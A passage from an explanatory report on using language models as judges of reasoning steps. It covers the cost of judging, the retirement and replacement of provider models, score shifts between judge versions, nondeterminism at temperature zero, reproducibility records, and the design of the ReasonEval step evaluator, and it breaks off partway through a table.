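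If the saving for step checking were also about a quarter, the cost of judging 80,000 solutions with GPT-6.2 Astra would fall from $26,880 to about $20,300. That figure is a guess, since Li and colleagues tested choices between two replies, not the marking of steps. Their recommended procedure also needs about 100 labelled examples of the developer's own material to set the threshold. If those were long proofs that took 250 hours to mark, paying markers about $26 an hour would cancel the saving, unless the developer needed the labels anyway.

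A cascade also can't correct the cheap judge's confident errors. JEV was confidently wrong more often when the worse reply was more elaborately written, which is a worrying weakness in a judge of long, fluent proofs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that three other cheap judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so replacing the stronger judge with another cheap one doesn't always help. JEV also gives no explanation, so the developer learns nothing about what went wrong in the solutions JEV settles by itself.

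### Whether falling prices remove the problem

Prices have dropped so quickly that any budget may soon be out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. At the 13-fold rate, a $10,000 grading job would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two.

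Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall in cost, 5- to 10-fold a year for the most cost-efficient models. They also found that the cost of always using the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models got bigger and reasoned for longer. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or went up.

Both trends can hold at once, and which one applies to a judge depends on what it grades. A team that keeps working on school-level problems can use a cheaper model each year without losing accuracy. But as a team's model improves, its errors become subtler and the team often moves to harder problems, so it may need a better judge than last year's. Paying for a better judge can cancel the savings, as OpenAI's price lists show. In June 2026 a judgement by GPT-5.5, then the most expensive of the flagship models on its price page, cost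 25 cents in the worked example. In November the same number of tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost almost 34 cents. GPT-6.2 Sol was much cheaper than either, but it saves money only if it judges well enough.

Roodman and Bye also find that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after models first reach it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to less than 5-fold a year two years later. Early users therefore pay far more than those who can wait a few months.

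A developer who switches to a cheaper judge mid-project must also pay to regrade the old solutions, but lower prices make that affordable. With GPT-6.2 Sol at half price, regrading the 40,000 solutions from the first ten versions would cost $1,680.

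## Dependence on a provider's model

The first part of the objection's fourth premise is that a proprietary judge can change or disappear. A provider can put a different model behind the same name, alter a model without telling anyone, withdraw it, or limit who may use it and for what. Providers document most of these practices themselves.

### Replacing the model behind a name

A developer requests a judge model by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model. Others are aliases, which the provider can move from one snapshot to another. A developer who uses an alias may therefore get a different judge partway through a project without changing any code.

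| Provider | Example of a fixed version | What an undated or automatic name does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | Points to a dated snapshot, as gpt-4-turbo-preview did |
| Anthropic, up to the 4.5 generation | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | Points to the most recent snapshot |
| Anthropic, from the 4.6 generation | claude-sonnet-4-6 | The undated name is itself the fixed version |
| Google | gemini-1.5-flash-002 | Points to the latest stable model |

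Anthropic's *Models overview* said in 2025 that the company usually pointed its model aliases to a new version within a week of release. Google Cloud still offers aliases that update automatically.

Anthropic's change in naming has caused some confusion. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) warn that their results for Claude Opus 4.7 may drift because the model's name carries no date. But Anthropic calls the idea that undated models change a common misconception, and says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. All three companies therefore offer fixed versions, and a developer can avoid most accidental replacements by choosing one.

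Choosing a fixed model version doesn't always prevent changes when another company runs the service. In 2024, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* announced that customers' copies of gpt-4 version 1106-preview would be upgraded to a later version starting August 15. OpenAI kept the original on its own service until 2026. Microsoft called the same upgrade a "breaking change" for users of certain image features in another preview version.

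When OpenAI withdrew several GPT-4 snapshots in March 2026, Make, a company that connects business software, said in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that it would send requests for those snapshots to GPT-4.1 and that the old name might still appear in a customer's settings. A judge set up this way could keep returning verdicts under the old model's name when GPT-4.1 was producing them.

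### Changes without notice

Unannounced changes to a fixed model version are the hardest to document, because outsiders can see only the model's replies. Anthropic has promised not to make such changes to its own models, but customers have to trust that it keeps this promise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) points out that a provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the model's name.

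A developer can watch for unannounced changes to the model by having it judge the same few items at regular intervals. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports such a check on 12 essays, run at temperature 0, the setting that makes replies least random. The check found no unannounced change, but it covered only a short period.

Lowering a judge model's temperature to reduce randomness is becoming harder. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings it removed from the October 2026 version of its service, and its models from Claude 4.7 on already rejected any value other than the default. Zhang and Yang found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 snapshots also rejected the setting. A developer who can't reduce the randomness has to run each test item several times to distinguish a change in the judge from random variation.

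### Retirement

Providers withdraw models openly and often, and this has already removed many of the judges in published research. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a later version of the same page, and Anthropic's list:

| Judge | Where researchers used or tested it | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Best judge on ProcessBench | 27 October 2025 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | One of the GPT-4 versions available when MT-Bench appeared | 26 March 2026 |
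| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hard2Verify | 15 June 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | The other such version | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Best judge on Hard2Verify | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hard2Verify | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | Parupudi's diagnosis of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 January 2027 |

Nobody can now repeat Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench grading through OpenAI's standard service, whichever GPT-4 snapshot they used. OpenAI's August list gives both March 26 and October 23, 2026, as shutdown dates for a third snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview, and both dates have passed. A notice on the company's forum, *Deprecation notice*, gives the October date.

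Choosing a fixed version of a model doesn't prevent the provider from withdrawing it. Liu, Wu and Fang named the exact OpenAI snapshots in their system so that others could repeat the work. OpenAI withdrew one of these, an o1 snapshot used to settle disagreements between other models, in October 2026, within two months of the paper appearing. It is due to withdraw their original judge, a GPT-4o mini snapshot, in January.

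Recent models mostly last a little over a year. GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months when it is retired, and Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly 12. Anthropic says it has historically begun retiring most models about a year after release. Google Cloud scheduled one Gemini 1.5 Flash version to retire exactly a year after release. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 is an exception, as it lasted more than three years. The retirement date can also depend on where the developer gets the model. For example, Microsoft scheduled the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo to end almost a year before OpenAI withdrew it.

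Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. But on October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. OpenAI says some customers may arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, but this is probably too expensive for a small research group.

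A grader fine-tuned from a proprietary model still depends on the provider. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from. It is also ending self-serve fine-tuning, and from January 6, 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs.

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again. Until it does, preserving the weights doesn't help researchers who need a retired model as a judge.

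A judge model's retirement matters more for longer projects. A team that spends six months improving a model can usually finish with the judge it started with, if it chooses a recent one. A benchmark meant to compare models over several years can't rely on any of these services. Its maintainers can use a new judge to regrade old solutions they saved, but they can't update scores that other people published without the solutions.

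### Limits on who may use a judge, and for what

A model can also become unavailable to some customers but not others, even in the middle of an experiment. In one case, Sunkavalli used Claude Sonnet 4 through Amazon Bedrock to score Portuguese essays. Before the English essays could be scored, the model was given "legacy" status and became unavailable to accounts like Sunkavalli's. Requests to score 12 test essays all failed, so the study has no English results for that judge.

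Some providers limit access for new users. Google Cloud noted in its list of older models that they were restricted for new projects, which would prevent a second team from repeating an earlier team's work. In May 2026, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, eight months before the cut-off for established customers.

Contracts can also restrict what a developer does with the verdicts. A clause against using a model's output to train competing models could cover an evaluator trained on a proprietary judge's verdicts, depending on what counts as competing. A team that plans to train such an evaluator needs to check the terms before paying for thousands of verdicts, and again before releasing the evaluator.

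Even with permission, the evaluator's training data depends on the original judge. After OpenAI retires GPT-5, for example, anyone extending Xu and colleagues' set of GPT-5 critiques will need another model to write the new ones, and the two models may differ in what they count as an error.

### Three ways a new version can change the scores

Version shift is the change in scores caused by replacing a judge. The best evidence on it comes from overall ratings of research proposals, scientific papers and school essays. None of it comes from checking reasoning steps, where errors such as false calculations leave less room for differences in taste. The shifts may therefore differ in size when judges check reasoning steps, but judges can probably change in the same ways.

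Zhang and Yang compared older and newer versions of three open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. All of them scored the same research proposals, drawn from machine-learning conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. The researchers downloaded exact copies of the models, so a provider couldn't have altered them during the study.

They represent a judge's score as:

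score = g(w · z + b)

Here z lists the judge's assessments of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives each criterion, and b is a constant that makes it stricter or more lenient. The function g turns the result into a number on the rating scale. A new version of the judge can differ in any of these.

If only b changes, the zero point of the scale moves, so every proposal's score shifts in the same direction and the ranking stays the same. A developer can then correct the new scores using a sample graded by both the old and new judges.

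If a judge changes how it weights the criteria, the order of the proposals can change. Suppose one proposal has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another has 5 and 8. A judge that gives soundness 70% of the weight scores them 6.8 and 5.9. A judge that gives it 40% scores them 5.6 and 6.8. Adjusting the final scores can't undo this reversal in general, because two proposals that score the same under the old weights can score differently under the new ones.

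If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution. It gives almost everything the same score, and no correction can recover the differences.

In the table, a positive shift means the new version is stricter. Agreement in order is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the proposals identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Pair | Shift in average score (standard deviations) | Agreement in order, old with new | Agreement of each version with its own second run, old / new |
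|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | −0.33 | 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | +0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | −0.45 | 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.76 |

The new version of Qwen differs from the old one mainly in being more lenient overall. The two versions' rankings agree almost as well as repeated rankings from the same version.

Gemma's average score barely changed between versions, and the small shift could be due to chance. But the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. This was probably an improvement, since the new Gemma's scores followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than any of the other five models' scores did, but switching to a better judge can still make old and new scores impossible to compare.

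The new Mistral model's scores were less fine-grained than its predecessor's, with 93% of the 300 proposals in the main test getting the same score. It still wrote a different explanation for each one. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed an average of 8.75 for flawed proposals and 8.0 for sound ones, so the defect counts still reflected some of the difference that the scores no longer showed. Its predecessor had listed slightly more defects for the sound proposals.

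The collapse also depended on the wording of the prompt. In a smaller set of 48 proposals, 90% received the same score under the original prompt and 65% did under a paraphrase. The same model could still tell good computer code from bad. A developer who knew only that the new model was a minor update, or that it did well on another task, would have had no warning of the collapse.

Version shift might occur because the newer model has more knowledge of the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this on Qwen and Gemma by giving both versions the same factual summaries of each proposal. The gap between versions hardly changed, and irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as much effect as relevant ones. But the summaries left out most of the defects reviewers had found, so better summaries might have helped more.

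### Larger shifts in proprietary judges

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found much larger shifts when models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Each model rated papers from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%. The newer version rejected 95 papers that the older one had accepted, and accepted none that the older one had rejected. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%.

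Even when Guo clarified the instructions by telling the two Opus versions that about 30% of submissions were accepted, the gap between them was 79 points on a smaller set of papers. Human reviewers of those papers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews. By that standard, the older version was far too lenient and the newer one too strict.

The two versions agreed much more on which papers were stronger than on how many to accept. On 57 papers, the correlation between their rankings was 0.73, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. When Guo accepted the top 30% of papers in each version's ranking, the two versions' decisions became much more similar.

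That remedy suits a conference with a fixed number of places, but not a developer who wants to know whether a model has improved. If the judge accepts the top 30% of each version's solutions, every version has a 30% pass rate. To compare versions, the developer would have to use the same judge to rank the old and new solutions together, which means grading the old ones again.

Part of the change came from the criticisms the judges wrote before choosing a rating. Guo removed the ratings from the reviews and had each model's two versions rate each other's criticisms. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer one's lowered the accepted share by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. After another model rewrote the Opus reviews in neutral language, the newer version's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older version's. GPT-6.1 Sol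 judged that the paper supported 83% of the newer version's criticisms and 87% of the older version's, so most of the additional criticism was probably sound. If a judge of reasoning steps got better at finding errors, pass rates would fall in the same way, even if the model under development had not changed.

A newer version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the one before it. In Zhang and Yang's study, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, but in two of the three open-weight pairs the newer model was more lenient. Sunkavalli's essay study found changes in both directions within one product line. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 45 points more on average than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points fewer than Sonnet 4.5. All five version changes in that study shifted the average score by more than chance would explain, though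 the smallest shift was only 19 points.

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli registered a hypothesis of "silent drift", which predicted that a new version of a model would become stricter or more lenient while its agreement with human marks stayed the same, so someone who tracked only agreement would miss the change. The data refuted this, since agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons. A developer who monitors agreement with human labels would therefore notice many version shifts, but would not learn from that figure whether scores had gone up or down.

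### Testing a new judge before using it

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judgements to find out what kind of shift has occurred. The developer keeps a fixed set of examples, called anchors, that includes clearly good and clearly flawed work. Both versions score them, more than once, and the developer asks three questions in order:

1. **Can the new judge still tell good work from bad?** If more than half of its scores are the same, or good and flawed examples get nearly the same average, the developer should not use it.
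2. **Has the order changed?** If the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second run, the developer should grade the old work again or keep the old judge.
3. **Has only the origin moved?** If more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change, the developer should use the anchors to convert old scores to the new scale.

The audit is good at detecting a collapse like Mistral's, because it is easy to notice when 93% of scores have the same value. It is less reliable for choosing between the other remedies. By the second test as written, the order changed in every pair where the researchers measured repeat runs, including the Qwen and GPT pairs, yet they treat those two as cases for conversion.

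The shift measured on the anchors can also be smaller or larger than the shift on other proposals. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed about acceptance on 12.5% of 48 anchors but on 33% of 220 other proposals, and converting the scores reduced the latter figure only to 19%. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchors than on the other proposals.

Sunkavalli's results are more encouraging for a developer who needs only averages. By scoring the same 20 essays with both versions, the developer would usually detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. Adjusting each version with 100 human-marked essays reduced the false 133-point decline between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to almost nothing on average. The judges still disagreed with the human marks on many individual essays.

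For step checking, regrading the old solutions is probably the better choice if the developer has kept them. Regrading requires no assumption about how the judge changed, and it often costs less than having experts label new anchors. The anchors are still useful because regrading alone would not reveal that a new judge accepts almost everything.

If the provider is about to retire the old judge, the developer should run it on the anchors while it is still available. Sixty days' notice is enough time to do this if the developer sees the notice.

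### What open weights change

Zhang and Yang's three main pairs were all open-weight, and one of them produced the worst failure in these studies. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not make its successor a compatible judge. But a developer who has downloaded the old model can keep using it, while a customer of a proprietary service can use it only until the provider retires it.

Control over a judge model requires a copy on machines the developer manages. Sunkavalli's Llama judges had open weights but ran on Amazon's service, and Amazon could withdraw or alter them like any other hosted model. If it did, the developer could download the same weights and run them elsewhere, though software differences might still change some verdicts.

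An old judge may miss more errors as the model under development improves. The developer may then have to upgrade, but can run both judges side by side for as long as the comparison requires.

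## Transparency and reproducibility

The rest of the fourth premise is that users of a proprietary judge can neither inspect it nor rerun it later. Xia and colleagues' phrase "transparency concerns" could mean at least four things. How much transparency users get depends on the type of model. In the table, "fully open" means that the model's developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights.

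| What "transparency" can mean | Proprietary service | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights and training data | Neither | Weights only | Both |
| Sight of the judge's reasoning and token probabilities | Often a summary of the reasoning; probabilities from some models | Both in full, on one's own machines | Same as open-weight |
| The same result on a rerun | No guarantee, and no reruns after retirement | Yes, with suitable software | Same as open-weight |
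| A full account of how a study used the judge | Up to the researchers | Up to the researchers | Up to the researchers |

Researchers who have a model's weights can study what happens inside it while it grades. But the weights are billions of numbers, and reading them won't tell a developer why the judge rejected a particular step in a solution. With access to the training data, users can check whether the judge was trained on the test problems or their solutions. If the owner of an open-weight model keeps that data private, users can't check this any better than they could for a proprietary model.

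A closed judge can also limit the reproducibility of a project that is otherwise open. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) worked only with open models and datasets because "good science requires reproducibility". They then evaluated their fine-tuned models with an open set of benchmarks and with GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 rated models trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples above models trained on more than 56,000, but the models trained on the larger datasets scored higher on the benchmarks. Anyone can still rerun the benchmarks, but nobody can repeat the GPT-4 evaluation because OpenAI has withdrawn the 2023 versions of the model.

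### What current proprietary models reveal

Developers who want repeatable verdicts have usually set the temperature to zero and supplied a seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. Proprietary services are withdrawing both settings. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat service, labels the seed as deprecated (users should stop relying on it) and says that even with a seed "determinism is not guaranteed". The page also deprecates the system fingerprint, a code that helped users notice when OpenAI had changed the system that runs a model. It still lists temperature, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept that setting while reasoning is on. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2, whose reasoning can't be turned off, to omit temperature.

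Intermediary services can hide this change. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, states in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that temperature settings for that model "will be ignored". A researcher who uses the model through OpenRouter could therefore report a temperature of zero without knowing that the setting had no effect.

Token probabilities, which help a developer separate tied ratings, are also hard to get from reasoning models. OpenAI's service can return the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, but support varies by model. GPT-5.4 returns them only with reasoning off, so a developer must choose between the probabilities and a more careful judgement. Norman and colleagues postponed an analysis of whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy because most of their nine providers didn't supply the probabilities.

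A judge model's full reasoning is generally unavailable. OpenAI's chat service reports how many reasoning tokens the model used but does not return their text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned at most a summary, which can leave out the point where the judge went wrong.

Some researchers no longer try to control the randomness in judges' verdicts. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to judge each case, and GPT-6 Astra to settle disagreements. It set no temperature or seed and kept one valid verdict per judge for each case. This design shows how often the judges disagree with one another, but not how often the same judge would give a different verdict if run again.

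### Why verdicts can change at temperature zero

A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. This happens because computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the sum to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

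The order of additions depends on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch to use its hardware more efficiently. When the batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several processor cores and combine the partial results, whereas in a large batch it may give each whole sum to a single core. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

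*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies changes in batch size as the main reason that language-model services give varying replies. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one graphics processor (GPU), the results were identical every time, but they changed when the batch size changed. The identical results are evidence against a common earlier explanation, that replies vary because processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

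When two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

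A judge that reasons for 8,000 tokens has many more chances to diverge than one that writes a single word, although different wording will often lead to the same verdict. Setting a seed doesn't prevent divergence, because it controls random sampling but not rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Sending requests one at a time doesn't fully prevent it either. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how reusing stored work on the beginning of a prompt can also cause variation, by changing how many tokens the model processes at once. Prompt caching makes a judge cheaper, but it could therefore occasionally change a verdict.

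### How often verdicts change in practice

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four proprietary judges ten times each on the same replies, at temperature zero and through Google Cloud. The flip rate, a measure of how often a rerun changes the verdict, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 chatbot prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was 4.9% overall and about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever varied, which implies that its verdict varied on roughly one comparison in eight. Batching is the likely cause, but Ayyagari didn't isolate it.

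The results of an earlier test are harder to interpret. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of replies that were deliberately close in quality. At the default temperature, about 14% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. Setting the temperature to zero made the verdicts more consistent, but some still changed. The main experiment also varied which reply came first, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the first one, so some of the apparent randomness was probably due to the order.

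Judges that return only a probability seem more consistent when the same input is repeated. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports sending 50 pairs of replies twice to each of five such services. Four made the same choice both times for every pair, and the fifth did so for 96% of the pairs. The probabilities still changed slightly between runs for all but one service. These models write no reasoning, so there are far fewer points at which two runs can diverge.

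Random changes of this size have little effect on a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose a judge's verdicts vary between runs on 60 of 500 solutions, and it accepts each of those half the time. The pass rate then has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points between runs. The choice of problems adds much more uncertainty, about 2.2 points for a model that solves 60% of them. Ayyagari's results fit this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models, the same ones made the top three and the top five in every run. With the less stable Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

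A developer who investigates one rejected solution, or trains a model on individual verdicts, can't rely on averaging. Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times and publishing the flip rate.

### Making an open-weight judge repeatable

Developers who run a judge on their own machines can prevent the variation by using batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab used this software, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. But it ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

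vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now offer deterministic modes of this kind. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that these modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per output token as the programs' standard settings. Each mode restricts the program to one conservative method for each kind of calculation. Detent, the researchers' own system, keeps many of the faster methods but fixes in advance the few values that would otherwise make the program switch between them as the batch changes. It took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings.

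Xin and colleagues also found that, without such a fix, varying only the server load changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level problems (2.5%) under SGLang's standard settings. The model was solving problems rather than judging solutions, but a judge running on the same software would be subject to the same rounding differences.

*CoRun* (2026) describes a system that gets the same guarantee by padding every batch to a fixed size while the model generates text, so the software doesn't need to change its method. *Vosti* (2026) warns that consistent arithmetic isn't enough, because the parts of the program that schedule requests and store earlier work must also behave consistently.

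Providers could also offer deterministic judging, but they have had a commercial reason not to. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing determinism forced its whole batch onto slower methods and cut the server's output by 56%. Detent causes a much smaller slowdown, so providers have less reason to avoid deterministic judging.

Even on a developer's own machines, using the same weights does not guarantee identical verdicts, because a different type of GPU or a new software version can change the rounding. A team that wants to reproduce verdicts exactly in two years should save the software and its settings with the model, and record the hardware.

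### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

A judge that repeats its verdict is stable but not necessarily correct. Norman and colleagues tested this by running most of their 21 judges three to five times on the same pairs of replies, at temperature zero and without reusing stored replies. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Test-retest reliability measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are across runs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Position bias measures how far the share of comparisons won by the reply shown first is from one half, so an unbiased judge scores about 0.

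| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping the order, JudgeBench | Agreement with correct labels beyond chance, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
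| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 15.6% | 0.715 |

Test-retest reliability is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, was the most repeatable judge in the study but had the worst position bias. On JudgeBench, swapping the two replies changed more than a third of its verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable judge but agreed with the correct labels far more often than Qwen did. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were both repeatable and accurate.

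The researchers suppressed the judges' reasoning where they could, so judges that reason at length may behave differently. Position bias also can't affect a judge that reads one solution at a time. But a step judge can be consistently wrong in other ways. For example, a judge that accepts every step is perfectly repeatable but finds no errors, and freezing its weights would preserve that fault.

Averaging many runs doesn't help with this kind of error either. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made essay grades more stable but no closer to human marks.

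### An open score or a closed critique

Anyone can download a small PRM with public weights and reproduce its scores, but the scores come with no explanation. If the PRM gave step 5 of the polar-coordinates example a score of 0.08, a reader couldn't tell from the score whether the problem was the range, the subtraction or a mistake by the PRM itself.

A proprietary judge model might write that a solution didn't need to subtract 2π because π/2 is already between 0 and 2π. Nobody outside the company can inspect the model, but the objection's correctness doesn't depend on what produced it, and a reader can check it against the problem in a few seconds.

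The critique is therefore more useful to a developer deciding what to fix. The PRM is better for a benchmark that has to apply the same standard for years, or for research on how a judge reaches its scores, though either method can still give a wrong verdict.

A critique can also mislead, because it might not describe how the model reached its verdict. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected some solutions but gave faulty explanations, so explanations need to be tested separately from verdicts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) assesses the quality of explanations in a separate stage, after checks on format, correctness and reliability.

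Critiques help much less when the judge accepts a solution than when it rejects one. A false objection gives the reader something specific to check, but a judge that misses an error may write only that every step is valid, and the reader then has to find the error in the solution itself. This limitation affects the most common mistakes of many judges, which err mainly by accepting wrong steps.

### Records that remain after the judge is gone

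Researchers who use a proprietary judge can still publish a complete record of what they did. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, provide a checklist of 45 questions on five cards, covering the purpose of an evaluation, its criteria, the trial stage, the final set-up and the checks on the results. The questions on the set-up ask for:

- the model's family, version and size, the date of access, the settings and the reason for choosing it
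- whether the model is proprietary, whether the researchers offer an open alternative, and whether their code is public
- the cost in fees and computing
- the prompts, including the criteria and any reference answers
- how the researchers turned the judge's output into a final score, and why they report it that way

These are modest requests, but Chehbouni and colleagues note that some papers name their judge only as "ChatGPT", with no version. The checklist also covers whether the researchers tested the judge's reliability and validity. It includes a request for non-aggregated results, but no question specifically covers the judge's raw replies, which other researchers need to check the scoring.

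Sunkavalli published 110,571 raw responses from the essay judges because the service had no seed that would let others regenerate them. Researchers can also store replies in a cache, a file that links each prompt to its reply, so that the analysis program reads the stored reply instead of calling the model. Ballı (2026) released a cache of about 17,800 calls for *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, and anyone can use it to recompute every reported number without paying for new calls.

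Ballı's study also shows why raw text is worth publishing. Ballı asked judges to choose between a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one written by another model. One judge, GLM, chose correctly 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish, and the gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. Ballı then read the Turkish items and found that a length limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had also cut the wrong answers down to a few words. With the limit corrected, the gap disappeared. Replaying the original cache would have reproduced the false result, but the stored text made it possible to find the mistake. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each condition before calculating any statistics.

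Another team could use a cache of step judgements to apply a different rule for unreadable replies, or to compare the verdicts with new human marks. It couldn't measure how much the verdicts vary from run to run unless the original researchers had stored several runs.

A cache also can't grade a new model's solutions, because each new solution makes a new prompt for which the cache has no reply. If a provider retires the judge after a team has tested ten versions of its model, the team still has the grades for those ten but can't use the cache to grade an eleventh.

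## Fine-tuned evaluators that score each step

The objection's fifth premise is that an open evaluator fine-tuned for the task judges about as well as a prompted proprietary model. Xia and colleagues based this claim on ReasonEval, a family of process reward models (PRMs) that beat GPT-4 at finding wrong steps in solutions to school and competition problems. PRMs did much worse in later tests on proofs.

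### How ReasonEval scores a step

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a probability for every possible next token. Xia and colleagues replaced this layer with one that gives the probabilities that a step is positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) or negative (wrong). The evaluator outputs these probabilities at the last token of each step, after processing that step and everything before it. It generates no text and scores every step in a single pass over the solution, so it needs much less compute than a judge that reasons for thousands of tokens.

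The training labels came from PRM800K, a collection OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People used the same three classes to mark the steps of GPT-4's solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The collection has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, excluding quality-control labels and steps that the labellers couldn't finish. Labellers only had to match the researchers' own labels 75% of the time to be admitted.

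ReasonEval calculates two scores for each step:

validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

Suppose the three probabilities for a step are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Its validity is 0.90 and its redundancy is 0.20. Xia and colleagues used cut-offs of 0.5 for validity and 0.15 for redundancy, so this step counts as valid but redundant, even though the evaluator gives it a 70% chance of being useful.

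A solution's validity is the lowest validity of any step, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy of any step:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
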